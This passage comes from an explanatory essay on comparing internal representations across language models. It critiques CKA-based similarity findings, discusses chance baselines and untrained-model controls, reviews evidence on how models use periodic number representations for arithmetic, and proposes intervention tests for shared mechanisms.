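The simple average of these four differences is 0.02, well below the overall difference of 0.067. Some of the overall difference may arise because the hard and easy problems contain different mixes of subjects. For mathematics, Usama and Chang propose that there are few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work alike. They acknowledge that they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

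The second result is that models are much more similar in their earlier layers than in their later ones. The researchers divided each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They infer that models process problems similarly but produce answers differently, and that findings about reasoning in late layers are unlikely to transfer from one model to another.

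Low CKA doesn't show that two models compute differently, so that inference goes too far. The two autoencoders described earlier, which stretched the month circle in different directions, computed exactly the same function, yet their CKA was 0.38. The figure of 0.274 is also hard to reconcile with the CKA of 0.917 that the same paper reports for deep layers.

For their third result, Usama and Chang used probes trained on one model to predict whether another model would answer correctly. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time, compared with 62.9 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions that the probes used changed only 1.5 per cent of answers in one test and 5.5 per cent in a larger one. The first test was very small because only five problems had been solved by all 14 models.

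Usama and Chang conclude that the models share information they barely use. But a signal can predict success without containing the answer. For example, a model might represent a question as long or unusual, which would predict errors but not help solve the question. Removing that signal should leave most answers unchanged, however the model uses the rest of its representation.

### Why untrained models look alike

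As a control, Usama and Chang compared untrained models with random weights and found an average CKA of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 for trained models. They conclude that much of the agreement comes from the shared transformer design, and that training makes models less alike.

Chance could account for much of the 0.864. The formula from Shi and colleagues gives an average CKA of 0.84 for two unrelated representations of 800 inputs, each spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions. For chance alone to average 0.864, the effective dimension would have to be about 690, out of a possible 799.

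If training concentrates the representations in fewer directions, it also lowers the chance level, so raw CKA can fall while real agreement rises. Suppose the chance level were 0.80 for the untrained models and 0.30 for the trained ones. The untrained models' CKA would then be 32 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the trained models' CKA would be 45 per cent of the way.

But chance can't explain the other score, neighbour overlap, which was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones. With five neighbours among 800 problems, the formula from Gröger and colleagues gives a chance level of 0.006, so the untrained models do place many of the same problems close together.

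Untrained transformers could get this agreement from the prompts. An untrained transformer's attention is close to even, so its state at the end of a prompt is roughly an average of random vectors for the words. Take two prompts of ten different words each, with five words in common. If the random vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the two averages have a cosine of 0.5, whichever random vectors the network has. Prompts that share words would therefore be neighbours in every such network. The four collections of prompts probably also differ in wording and format, which would add to the effect.

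Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the same problem with images in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They compared the first layers of two trained networks with each other, then did the same for two networks whose weights they had scrambled with noise. The scrambled pair had the higher CKA, 0.99 compared with 0.95. They then subtracted the part of each network's table of similarities that could be predicted from the similarities between the raw images. CKA fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair but only to 0.72 for the trained pair.

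The demonstration used only 20 images, and in further tests the correction helped little in the deeper half of the network. Still, the demonstration shows how the inputs can produce a high score for random networks. Usama and Chang cite this work but report uncorrected scores, so their comparison doesn't establish that training makes models less alike in what they learn.

*The Platonic Defense* (2026), by contrast, found that trained image encoders scored 30 to 100 times higher for alignment than untrained ones. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) found that the more a trained network had in common with other trained networks, the better it predicted activity in the visual cortex of macaques, with a correlation of 0.74. For untrained networks, the correlation was 0.06. So the same degree of agreement can reflect something useful that networks have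 learned, or merely the inputs they were all given.

### Evidence that models use the waves

Number addition is the best case for a shared geometry with a shared use. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B build a representation of the sum at the end of an addition problem, from the same kind of line and circles that encode the two numbers. In GPT-J they traced the steps:

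1. A few attention heads (separate units within the attention part), mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' representations to the end of the prompt.
2. The feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a representation of the sum.
3. Layers 19 to 27 turn that representation into the answer.

Removing the dimensions of the line and circles from a number's representation damaged GPT-J's addition about as much as removing the whole representation. The model therefore needs these dimensions to add.

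How the model combines the waves is less clear. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed the clock algorithm but couldn't isolate the multiplication it requires. Their evidence was also weaker for Llama, and they attribute this to its different feed-forward design. Each Llama neuron multiplies two values computed separately from its input, while a GPT-J neuron computes only one.

Feucht and colleagues later found that about 17 of Llama's 28 addition neurons use this feature when adding months, days and hours, with one reading for the starting point and the other for the interval. GPT-J can't add this way, so the two models may take different steps from the same waves for the inputs to the same waves for the sum.

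Štefánik and colleagues tested whether sharper waves lead to better arithmetic. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they moved its internal state towards the wave pattern for the right one. In three models, this corrected up to 30 per cent of multiplication errors and up to 42 per cent of division errors, depending on the layer. The method relied on the researchers to supply the right answer and choose the best strength of shift for each layer. But the corrections show that, in more than one model, later layers can use the pattern to produce an answer.

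### Testing a mechanism in a new model

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Feucht and colleagues' account also holds for another model. Finding the month circle there isn't enough, and neither is finding waves with a period of ten. The researcher needs interventions for which the rival accounts predict different results:

| Intervention | If the model rotates the circle | If it adds numbers |
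|---|---|---|
| **Copy the state for "three months after December" into an addition problem** | 3, or no clear number | 15 |
| **Copy the state for "6 + 8 =" into a question about months** | No orderly change | February |
| **Disable the neurons that perform addition** | Questions about months still work | Both tasks fail |

Correct answers on ordinary questions can't replace these tests, because two mechanisms can give the same answers but respond differently to interference. *Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) compares a lookup table for modular addition with a single shared rule that gives exactly the same probabilities. With 12 numbers, the table has 144 separate entries, each with 11 probabilities that can vary freely, so small changes can alter its predictions in 1,584 independent ways. Any change to the shared rule affects all the sums together, so its predictions can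 change in only 11 independent ways.

Researchers also have to allow for differences in coordinates. *Beyond the Readout* describes tests of Gemma 4 12B on addition and subtraction in both text and pictures. Copying the number subspace directly from one task to another produced 45.5 per cent of the expected effect on the answer. Applying a single rotation and change of scale raised this to 91.4 per cent. A failed direct copy is therefore weak evidence against a shared mechanism, even within one model.

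To test whether two models share a mechanism, a state translated from one model and patched into the other should be compared with a patch from the second model's own run on the same problem. If the mechanism is the same, the translated state should change the answer to the same number or month as the model's own patch does, not just to any wrong answer, and should do so nearly as often.
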